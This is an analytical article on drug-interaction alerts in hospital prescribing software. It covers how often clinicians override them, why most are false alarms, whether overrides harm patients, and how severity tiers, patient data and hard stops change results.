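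Suppose a doctor orders clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who already takes a proton pump inhibitor for stomach acid. The database rates the interaction between the two drugs as severe, so an alert opens. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, such an alert explains the interaction and the harm it could do, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping one of the drugs. The doctor can follow the advice or override the alert by picking a reason from a list. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports that, among interactions in the highest risk category, this pair was the one staff at a hospital in Jeddah overrode most often.

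The rule uses little information about the patient. It triggers an alert even when the doctor has already weighed the risk, or when the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. Some alerts also keep returning. *Physician and pharmacist satisfaction and clinical needs*, a survey of users of the South Korean national checking system, notes that warnings about age and pregnancy reappear for as long as the patient's status is unchanged.

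### Why the thresholds are low

A low alert threshold protects against the error everyone fears, a missing warning. According to *"Alert fatigue" caused by the increasing number of drug interaction warnings*, a short newsletter item in Pharmacist's Letter, its readers' systems are programmed to catch as many problems as possible. This is probably because a missing rule is riskier for the vendor than a needless alert. If a vendor leaves out a rule and a patient is injured, the omission is easy to identify afterwards and the vendor may be blamed. A needless alert takes a clinician a few seconds, and the vendor doesn't pay for that time. A hospital that switches off a rule takes on the same risk of blame.

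There is also a respectable safety argument for a low alert threshold. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, warn that making alerts more specific could lead to dangerous false negatives, in which the software misses a real hazard. Removing rules safely requires knowing which ones are unimportant, and the evidence is often poor. The Korean rules on age and pregnancy rest mainly on the chemical structure of drugs and on animal studies, because few clinical data exist. Research on interactions has a similar weakness. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* notes that studies often count matches in a database and rarely check whether anyone was harmed. By such counts, up to 71% of hospital patients have a potential interaction.

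*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how US hospitals and clinics used tens of billions of dollars in federal subsidies to adopt commercial record systems whose main limitations had not been addressed. Excessive alerts were one of the results.

### How often clinicians override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, gives the most recent pooled estimate for drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a higher rate, 90% (85% to 95%).

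The spread of override rates around the two averages matters more than the gap between them. In the 2024 review the I² statistic was 100%, meaning that practically all the variation between studies came from real differences rather than chance. An average of such different results does not predict the rate at any one hospital. The range has also changed little since a 2006 review of 17 publications, cited in Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026), in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

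Override rates vary partly because the alerts themselves differ. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes one study in which clinicians accepted 85.7% of interruptive alerts about drug interactions but only 25.1% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for people over 65. High override rates are therefore common but not inevitable, even for interaction alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports an even larger contrast at a tertiary specialty hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels.

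| Alert level | Alerts | Led to interception | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| All levels | 123,914 | 40,877 | 33.0% |

The overall rate doesn't reflect the rate at any of the three levels. The comparison can't show why the rates differ, because the more serious alerts were also harder to get past. Doctors may have responded to the danger, to that difficulty, or to both.

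The definition of an override accounts for more of the spread. At the hospital in Seoul, Cha and colleagues used the software's logs to count an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged, and found that doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar rate of about 64% in the emergency department. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues read the patients' records for 382 alerts in the same department. According to the logs, doctors had overridden 200 of these and accepted 182. The records showed that many doctors had deleted the order after the alert and entered it again later. Park and colleagues counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, which raised the total to 355, or 92.9%. At least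 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore overrides.

The rise from 64% to 93% isn't entirely due to the definition. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had meanwhile changed its database. But their finding suggests that override rates based on logs alone may be too low wherever doctors can delete an order and enter it again.

Pharmacists override alerts too. In the last three months of 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies of one US health system overrode 93,010 alerts, about 1,000 a day. Duplicate drugs accounted for 36% of these, food interactions for 29%, and interactions between drugs for only 7%. The rule for duplicates counted expired prescriptions as active, so it often warned about drugs the patient no longer took. For 89% of the overrides, the pharmacists chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons, so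 there is little record of what they had considered. The override rate can't be calculated from these figures because they include only overridden alerts. At the hospital in Jeddah, both a physician and a pharmacist overrode each of 11,350 high-level alerts in four months.

The reasons clinicians enter for overriding alerts do little to explain their decisions. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the most common ones, such as "Will monitor", reveal little about alert fatigue. A doctor who enters "Will monitor" may intend to monitor the patient, or may have picked the quickest option on the list.

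### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate alert is usually wrong when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 orders, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 92% of its alerts would be false alarms.

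| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 alerts, 90 are right, or 8.3%. This share is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts) = 90 ÷ (90 + 990) = 8.3%

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 99 times as many safe orders as dangerous ones, and even a small error rate on the safe orders produces many false alarms. A clinician who obeyed every alert would change 990 safe orders to correct 90 dangerous ones.

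Raising sensitivity barely increases the share of alerts that are correct. If the software flagged every dangerous order, there would be 100 true alerts among 1,090, or 9.2%. If specificity rose to 99% instead, false alerts would fall from 990 to 99, and 48% of all alerts would be correct. Lowering the alert threshold can reduce that share. Suppose it raises sensitivity to 99% but reduces specificity to 80%. The software then catches nine more dangerous orders but produces 990 more false alerts, or 110 for each additional catch. Clinicians see nearly twice as many alerts and only 4.8% are correct, although the vendor can truthfully say that the system misses fewer dangerous orders.

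The emergency department in Seoul had results similar to the first example. Its software produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 orders (10.5%, compared with 10.8% in the first example). A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each of 382 sampled alerts suited the patient's condition and was useful for the order. Only 28 (7.3%) met both criteria.

The close match is partly a coincidence. Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant, and left out interactions and any alerts whose relevance was hard to judge. Their 7.3% therefore doesn't apply to all alerts in the department. The three reviewers also agreed only moderately about relevance, with a kappa of 0.47. An alert can be relevant even when the order isn't dangerous, so the reviewers' measure differs slightly from the one in the example.

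Injuries prevented by alerts are rarer still. Pharmaceutical Press describes a US analysis which estimated that alerts on 279,476 prescriptions had prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one for every 700 prescriptions with alerts. The rate is low partly because clinicians override alerts and partly because many risky orders injure nobody. A clinician could therefore answer hundreds of alerts without seeing one that prevented an injury.

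### Fatigue or judgment

Clinicians may override alerts because they have seen them too often or because they sensibly judge them to be poor. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue based on repetition, in which physicians respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. If this desensitization is the main cause, we would expect clinicians to respond often to a new alert at first and then less over time, even if it remains equally useful. If they are instead judging the quality of alerts, we would expect them to keep responding to good ones.

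In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared desensitization with a related explanation, cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive so much information that they cannot easily pick out the useful alerts. The study covered 112 physicians and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. These clinicians received 326,203 alerts about interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about things such as vaccinations and blood tests.

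Ancker and colleagues looked for overload by testing whether clinicians accepted a smaller share of alerts if they had more alerts, more repeated alerts or sicker patients. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year. The rate did not vary with the number of patients or visits, so busier clinicians were no more likely to override reminders.

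The results for drug alerts were weaker. About a third of these alerts were repeats, and acceptance again fell as repeats increased, but after adjustment for other factors the decline could have been due to chance. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, a difference that remained after adjustment for how sick their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. If so, they may learn more from the same warning, which fits the idea that clinicians respond to how useful an alert is.

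To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then fell. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is only modest evidence against desensitization, because none of the six was a drug alert. The clinics had also used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians may have learned to dismiss all kinds of alerts before the study began. The link between repeated alerts and lower acceptance could reflect either desensitization or the fact that repeats are less informative.

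Other studies do find a decline. In an experiment cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. For drug alerts, the best evidence comes from Seoul, where Cha and colleagues followed 993 doctors for 18 months after the launch of a new system. Overrides began to rise faster after the twelfth month, although the software had changed little. The average difference between a doctor's override rate in the first 12 months and the last six was 4.9%, and it was larger for doctors who received many alerts. The override rate for allergy alerts at two US academic centres also rose, from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

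These increases are small compared with the starting rates. Most overrides in Seoul would have occurred without the later rise, so fatigue that builds up over months can explain only a minor part of them. The increases may also reflect good judgment rather than fatigue, since a doctor who has found an alert useless 50 times has reason to override it sooner.

In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) analysed 66,049 alerts that reminded doctors at a hospital in Singapore to consider removing a urinary catheter. The alert was not about drugs, but it was new to all 1,152 doctors, so the researchers could follow their responses from the first exposure. Doctors took an average of 5.90 seconds to respond the first time and 2.43 seconds the 60th time. They dismissed 91.2% of the alerts and closed 13% of all alerts in under a second, too quickly to have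 read them.

Wang and colleagues calculated a "habit strength" for each doctor, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (response − old habit strength)

The response is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1, habit strength is 0.10 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten in a row. An increase of one standard deviation in habit strength was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on the learning rate. The pattern was similar for interns and senior specialists.

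Habit strength in this formula is a weighted record of past dismissals, which would also predict future dismissals for reasons other than habit. The alert came back each time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone gave a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal, and the average patient triggered more than 30 alerts. A doctor who had already decided to leave the catheter in, but clicked "dismiss" instead of entering a reason, would produce a long series of quick dismissals from a single decision. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of alerts each doctor received about each patient, but the data do not record what the doctor was thinking.

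Doctors describe overriding alerts out of both habit and judgment. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some no longer noticed passive alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest, and one compared the task to "whack-a-mole". But many of those who dismissed alerts this way did not feel fatigued and considered the method quick and effective. Some found alerts useful even when they overrode them immediately, because the alerts had briefly made them think. A few complained that some alerts took too much effort to understand.

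The records from Seoul allow a more direct test because reviewers judged whether each alert was relevant. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%). They were evidently using some judgment, since the two rates would have been about the same if they had ignored alerts indiscriminately. However, the 54% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 28 alerts, and some doctors may have corrected the order without noticing the warning.

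The two explanations can also work together. Ancker and colleagues draw on research into alarms in other fields, where people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is correct, a pattern known as probability matching. Clinicians who see many false alerts would then reasonably expect little from later ones, including the rare correct one. On the available evidence, poor alerts are the main reason for high override rates, and repetition makes the problem somewhat worse.

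### Why an override rate does not measure fatigue

Researchers have written about alert fatigue for years without agreeing on how to detect it. Ray and colleagues checked 22 systematic reviews of alerts, published up to 2024, for an operational definition of fatigue, meaning a stated criterion for deciding whether it is present. Only one review gave one, and it used the number of alerts as a substitute for fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, which researchers often treat as a sign of fatigue.

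The earlier example shows why that is a mistake. The software flags 1,080 orders, of which 90 are dangerous, and three clinicians respond to the alerts differently.

| Clinician | Override rate | Dangerous orders corrected, of 90 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 92% | 90 |
| Overrides 92% of alerts at random | 92% | 7 or 8 |
| Overrides every alert | 100% | 0 |

The first two clinicians have the same override rate, but one corrects every dangerous order the software flags and the other corrects almost none. Override rates differ by only eight percentage points between perfect attention and no attention. If the software were right half the time, the attentive clinician would override 50% of alerts. A difference in override rates between two hospitals may therefore reflect the quality of their alerts rather than how tired their clinicians are.

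The best way to reduce wrong overrides depends on why clinicians make them. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians often wrongly overrode interaction alerts, although they overrode some other types of alert more often. General fatigue should produce similar rates for every type of alert. The clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case a clearer warning about severity would help more than fewer alerts.

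Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences. Overriding an alert can be appropriate if the alert is wrong. A doctor who begins to miss correct alerts is therefore fatigued, but one who only learns to dismiss useless alerts faster is not. Nobody has yet validated the measure, and a hospital would need a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which is hard to get where clinicians have used alerts for a decade. Someone would also have to check individual alerts and responses against the patients' records. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

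## What happens when correct alerts are overridden

A correct alert points to a real hazard, but overriding it can still be reasonable. A doctor may know that two drugs interact and prescribe both because the alternatives are worse and staff are already monitoring the patient's blood. Reviewers at a hospital in China examined 1,501 alerts from 2022. They judged that 42% of the alerts should not have appeared, but agreed with the decision to override in 80% of cases. They therefore considered both the alert and the override reasonable in at least 38% of cases. To learn whether overrides harm patients, researchers have to judge each one against the patient's record.

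### How reviewers judge an override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides and describes the usual method for judging whether an override was appropriate. A group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then read the patient's chart, apply the criteria and settle disagreements by discussion. They typically accept an override if the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction, or if the doctor promised to monitor the patient and the guidelines advise monitoring.

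Reviewers in the same study usually agree, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 in Poly and colleagues' review. A high kappa shows only that two people applied the same criteria in the same way, not that the criteria were right or that another team would have chosen them. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

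The choice of alerts explains part of this range. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%, which may be the source of the range's lower end. About half of the alerts concerned a newer oral anticoagulant ordered with a heparin injection. Elsewhere, such alerts have often appeared because the doctor was switching anticoagulants and the software still listed the old one as active.

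A US academic health centre with a newly installed record system is near the other end of the range. Between April 2016 and March 2017, its clinicians overrode 193 alerts about the most dangerous interactions, drug pairs the centre had previously designated as hard stops. Reviewers approved of one of these overrides (0.5%). They approved of 68.7% of the overrides for other high-priority interactions at the same centre.

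The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which overrides a study reviews. For interaction alerts, the lowest share in Poly and colleagues' table is 0%, which appears to come from 15 overrides for which clinicians had picked "Inaccurate warning" as their reason.

Two studies of outpatients from 2009 to 2011 are harder to reconcile. In one, reviewers judged 12% of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. In the other, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, they judged 68.2% appropriate. The 496 overrides in the second study came from the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and the system had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Both should have lowered the approval rate. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different criteria, for instance about how much credit to give a doctor who wrote "will monitor".

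### Results by alert type

Four of the studies in the review allow a comparison by alert type. Nanji and colleagues led two, one of outpatients and one of inpatients. In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts on two million orders, and the team reviewed the charts for 600 overrides. The inpatient study covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Wong and colleagues studied intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston twice, first when the hospital used its own software and again after it bought a commercial system. The table gives the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. The figures come from Poly and colleagues, except the inpatient figures for age and kidney function, which come from Nanji and colleagues' paper.

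| Alert type | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – | – |
| Interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Dose | – | – | – | 43.9% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 57% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 27% | 87.5% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override alerts about allergies and duplicate drugs. Many allergy alerts came from poor records. In the later intensive care study, acetaminophen (paracetamol) was the drug most often involved. Only ten of its 99 overrides were for patients with a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The other patients had a recorded allergy to a combination product, such as acetaminophen with oxycodone, and may have reacted to the other ingredient.

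Most overrides of alerts about the patient's age were wrong. The lowest share of appropriate overrides, 14.3% in intensive care in 2016–2017, is less alarming because clinicians overrode only 2.3% of these alerts, or 21 in total. The figure for dose alerts is based on 41 overrides.

How often doctors were wrong to override alerts about kidney function depended heavily on the alerts themselves. In the first three studies, most of these overrides were mistakes. Doctors kept a drug or dose that the patient's kidneys could not handle, although the software had suggested a better one. In the fourth study, nearly nine in ten were sound. The hospital had replaced its own tailored rules with a supplier's, and about half of the overrides now concerned potassium or magnesium, for which the old system had issued no kidney alerts. PSNet (2021) summarises a one-year study of another new record system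 in which nearly all kidney alerts were inappropriate and clinicians overrode every one. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's figures to tell which of its own alerts doctors are wrong to override.

### Harm after an override

In the 2016–2017 study, Wong and colleagues also followed patients after the override. They selected 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units. The patient received the drug after 1,636 of these, and reviewers looked for injuries linked to the hazard in the alert. The reviewers did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate. They found 56 adverse drug events, but called only four definite. The other 52 were possible events, such as confusion in a patient whose illness could also have caused it.

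There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Patients whose doctors overrode an alert inappropriately also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer, though this may be partly because sicker patients stay longer and need riskier drugs.

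The sixfold difference probably overstates the danger because of how the researchers defined events. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, a measurement on the heart tracing. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. When reviewers judged an override, they considered the patient's QTc before the drugs were given, and they counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds afterwards as an adverse drug event. If a patient's interval was already long, they could therefore judge the override inappropriate and also count an event, even if the new drug had lengthened the interval only slightly. QTc prolongation accounted for 36 of the 50 events rated serious.

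Only one event was life-threatening. The patient had arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug. A clinician overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers judged the override possibly related to the event.

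The published rates also imply that most events followed overrides the reviewers had judged appropriate. There were 56 events in 1,636 overrides, or 3.4 per 100, which is close to the rate for appropriate overrides alone. Only about 80 of the overrides can therefore have been inappropriate, and they would account for roughly 13 of the events. The other 43 or so followed decisions that looked reasonable on the chart. In an appropriate override, the doctor accepts a justified risk, so some patients will still have an event.

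The study at the US academic health centre found a smaller difference. Patients received the drug after 423 of the reviewed overrides, and 29 adverse drug events followed. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones (P = .038). All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that examined injuries found more after inappropriate overrides, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Even so, in both studies described here, more than 80% of inappropriate overrides led to no detectable injury.

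These studies can't show how many injuries the alerts would have prevented if doctors had followed them. A doctor who followed an alert might have chosen a drug with its own risks, or left the patient untreated for a while. Estimating the number of injuries prevented requires comparing patients whose doctors received alerts with similar patients whose doctors did not.

### Whether interaction alerts help patients

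Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), which summarizes Nanji and colleagues' hospital study, states that medication alerts "have yet to improve clinical outcomes".

In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for trials and prospective studies published from 1990 through 2024 that compared interaction checking with similar care without it. They found eight studies, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients in total.

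| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing changed as intended | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Adverse interaction of the targeted kind | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would make the intended change, though the interval only just excludes no effect. For injuries, the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase. Deaths were more common with alerts (0.14%) than without (0.07%), but this is weak evidence of harm. At these rates, there can't have been more than about 60 deaths in all the studies together, so a difference of this size could be chance. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that the alerts have shown no significant benefit in outcomes that matter to patients. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the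 alerts have no effect.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of all types of alert, reported more favourable results. Prescribing improved in 58 of the studies (84%). Only ten or eleven studies reported on patient outcomes (the review gives both figures), and seven of these found benefits, including fewer falls, less kidney damage and shorter hospital stays.

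These findings are mostly consistent. The 84% refers to prescribing, and Holbrook and colleagues also found that prescribing changed. The larger review covers every type of alert, and among the main types, interaction alerts and alerts about a patient's other illnesses did worst. In studies that could isolate the effect of a single type, prescribing improved in 5 of 10 for interaction alerts, compared with 9 of 11 for alerts based on laboratory results and 6 of 7 for dose checks.

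The study designs differ as well. Fifty-six of the 69 studies compared periods before and after the alerts or followed a trend over time, and only 12 of these accounted for seasonal changes. Prescribing improved in 89% of the 56 studies but in only 62% of the randomized trials. Counting favourable studies also gives small and large improvements the same weight.

The gap between prescribing and injuries therefore reconciles much of the evidence, but it doesn't explain the seven studies that found benefits for patients. Five of those were not randomized. Another was a Dutch trial in which patients spent less time in intensive care. Holbrook and colleagues describe a three-hour reduction in one study, quite possibly the same trial, as minor and possibly irrelevant. If it is the same trial, one review counted as a benefit a result that another dismissed.

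Studies can be expected to show clearer effects on prescribing than on injuries, because most patients who receive a risky combination come to no harm. If 10% of patients would otherwise receive a risky pair of drugs, the pair injures 2% of those who take it, and alerts prevent half of these prescriptions, injuries would fall from 20 to 10 per 10,000 patients. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance. That total of 47,000 is more than the number of patients in all eight studies that Holbrook and colleagues pooled. Most of those trials also randomized groups such as wards or practices rather than individuals, which requires still more patients. The studies so far might well have missed even a halving of injuries from a dangerous combination.

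The gap can also be real, because doctors may change the orders that are easiest to change, which may not be the ones most likely to cause injury. A doctor who follows a sensible alert may also expose the patient to a different risk. In one of the 69 studies in the review, an alert encouraged surgeons to give antibiotics for a shorter time after heart surgery. More wounds then became infected, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

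### Removing alerts of little value

The obvious remedy is to show doctors fewer, better alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review of safety practices, rates the evidence that decision support prevents adverse drug events as low in strength for ordinary systems and moderate for improved or targeted ones. Its conclusion covers decision support for drugs in general, so it doesn't contradict the disappointing result for interaction alerts.

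The best test of removing alerts is the Dutch trial reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024). The trial studied nine intensive care units over one year as they switched, one after another in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each unit with itself before the switch and with units that have not yet switched.

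Among 9,887 patients, nurses gave 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses before the switch and 26.2 after it, a drop of 26%. After adjusting for differences between the patients and between the units, Bakker and colleagues attribute a 12% drop to the new alerts (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The researchers have since published their lists of high-risk and low-risk combinations so that other units can use them, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

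The trial is good evidence that a short list of alerts works, but weaker evidence that removing alerts makes the remaining ones work better. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial and the other four gained them, so the 12% combines the effects of removing and adding alerts. The main outcome was the number of risky combinations given, not injuries.

Approval rates can help a hospital decide which alerts to remove, and Poly and colleagues suggest starting with duplicate-drug, allergy and formulary alerts (which tell the doctor that the hospital prefers another product). But switching off a whole category would be a mistake. Three of the four definite injuries in Wong and colleagues' later study followed overridden allergy alerts. Reviewers approved of 89% of overrides when the ordered drug simply matched a recorded allergy, but only 69% when the recorded reaction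 was potentially life-threatening. A hospital could safely drop many of the simple-match alerts while keeping those for potentially life-threatening reactions.

A hospital also has to keep up this work. Brigham and Women's had spent years refining the rules in its own software. After it switched to a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and doctors overrode some types of alert much more often.

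### Sorting alerts by severity

A hospital can keep minor alerts but display them less prominently, and interrupt the doctor only for serious ones. At the specialty hospital described earlier, doctors heeded mandatory alerts far more often than reminders, but this may have been either because the mandatory alerts warned of greater danger or because they were harder to bypass.

Clinicians at the US academic health centre overrode 87.3% of alerts about the most dangerous interactions and 95.8% of other high-priority alerts. Once the most dangerous interactions no longer triggered a hard stop, their severity made little difference to how often clinicians overrode the alerts. This suggests that the extra effort at the specialty hospital mattered at least as much as the warning's label, though the two hospitals differed in many other ways.

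Severity levels also depend on whose database a hospital buys. Researchers who compared record systems in several countries found that suppliers had no common standard for grading interactions. Most of the systems had alerts for most of the interactions that experts consider high priority, but doctors could usually dismiss the alerts easily.

### Using data about the patient

Many false alarms would disappear if the software used information the hospital already has. It could check the patient's latest heart tracing before showing an alert about drugs that lengthen the QTc interval. It could withhold a potassium alert for a patient with kidney disease if a recent blood test showed a normal potassium level and the order was for a single dose. It could also withhold an allergy alert if the patient has since taken the same drug without trouble.

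The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. Alerts based on laboratory results improved prescribing in most of the studies that tested them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* singles out one study of doses for patients with poor kidney function, in which fewer patients suffered kidney damage after the hospital introduced passive alerts. The paper calls this evidence compelling, but the study followed a trend over time and had no randomized comparison.

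Wong and colleagues suggest that clinicians accepted nearly all alerts about older patients because these were the most specific to the patient. They also propose using override reasons to prompt follow-up. If a doctor orders digoxin and amiodarone, two heart drugs that interact, and overrides the alert with "will monitor", the software could immediately offer an order for the blood test needed to do so. The hospital could later check whether anyone had done the test. This would not help with interactions that no test can detect in time. Some newer systems use machine learning to decide which alerts to show, and these can fail in different ways.

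### Hard stops

If doctors override even the most important alerts, a hospital can remove the override option. Brian Strom and his team at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. They studied the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect.

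The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. When a clinician in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, the software blocked the order. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because a clinician who still wanted both drugs could get past it with extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy. The second group worked under the hospitals' standard practice. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes.

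Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the lower rate, the hard-stop group would have withdrawn about 26 orders, so the block led to roughly 85 more withdrawals. Alert fatigue probably had little effect on this result, since the 342 alerts came from some 8,826 prescriptions counted by Penn Medicine, and most of the clinicians can never have seen one of these alerts.

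The trial began in August 2006, and the university's ethics board stopped it after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 50, or one delay for every 21 additional orders that clinicians withdrew.

Accounts of the consequences conflict. Penn Medicine announced that none of the four patients came to harm, but Strom said that putting the stop in place "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The scientific abstract refers to clinically important delays, which doesn't settle whether patients were harmed. A patient who goes without warfarin may develop a clot, and an untreated infection can become dangerous within days, so the board had reason to act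 even if all four recovered.

The main outcome was whether doctors withdrew their orders, so it can't show whether the stop did more good than harm. Withdrawing an order benefits a patient only if they could do without the drug. If a doctor gave up because the block was too much trouble, the withdrawal would have counted as a success even if the patient needed the antibiotic. The outcome also doesn't show how many of the additional withdrawals prevented a bleed.

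The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let *p* be the share of blocked orders that really are wrong for the patient, *S* the average harm that the block prevents when it is right, and *D* the average harm from delay when it is wrong. The hard stop does more good than harm if

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

A false alarm from an ordinary alert takes a few seconds of the doctor's time, but a mistaken hard stop may harm the patient by delaying treatment. If a needless delay does a quarter as much harm as a correct stop prevents, a hard stop must be right more than 20% of the time to prevent more harm than it causes. The ordinary alert in the earlier example, with a positive predictive value of about 8%, would fall short if it were made a hard stop.

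Letting doctors override alerts therefore protects patients from errors in the rules. Warfarin with this antibiotic was a poor candidate for a hard stop because some patients need both, with closer monitoring or a changed dose. The 193 overrides at the US academic health centre make a better case for a hard stop, since reviewers could justify only one of them. Before blocking such a combination, a hospital would still need a quick way to approve exceptions and someone to watch for delays from the first day. In Philadelphia, four patients had their treatment delayed even though there was a way past the block.

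## When the software is wrong or silent

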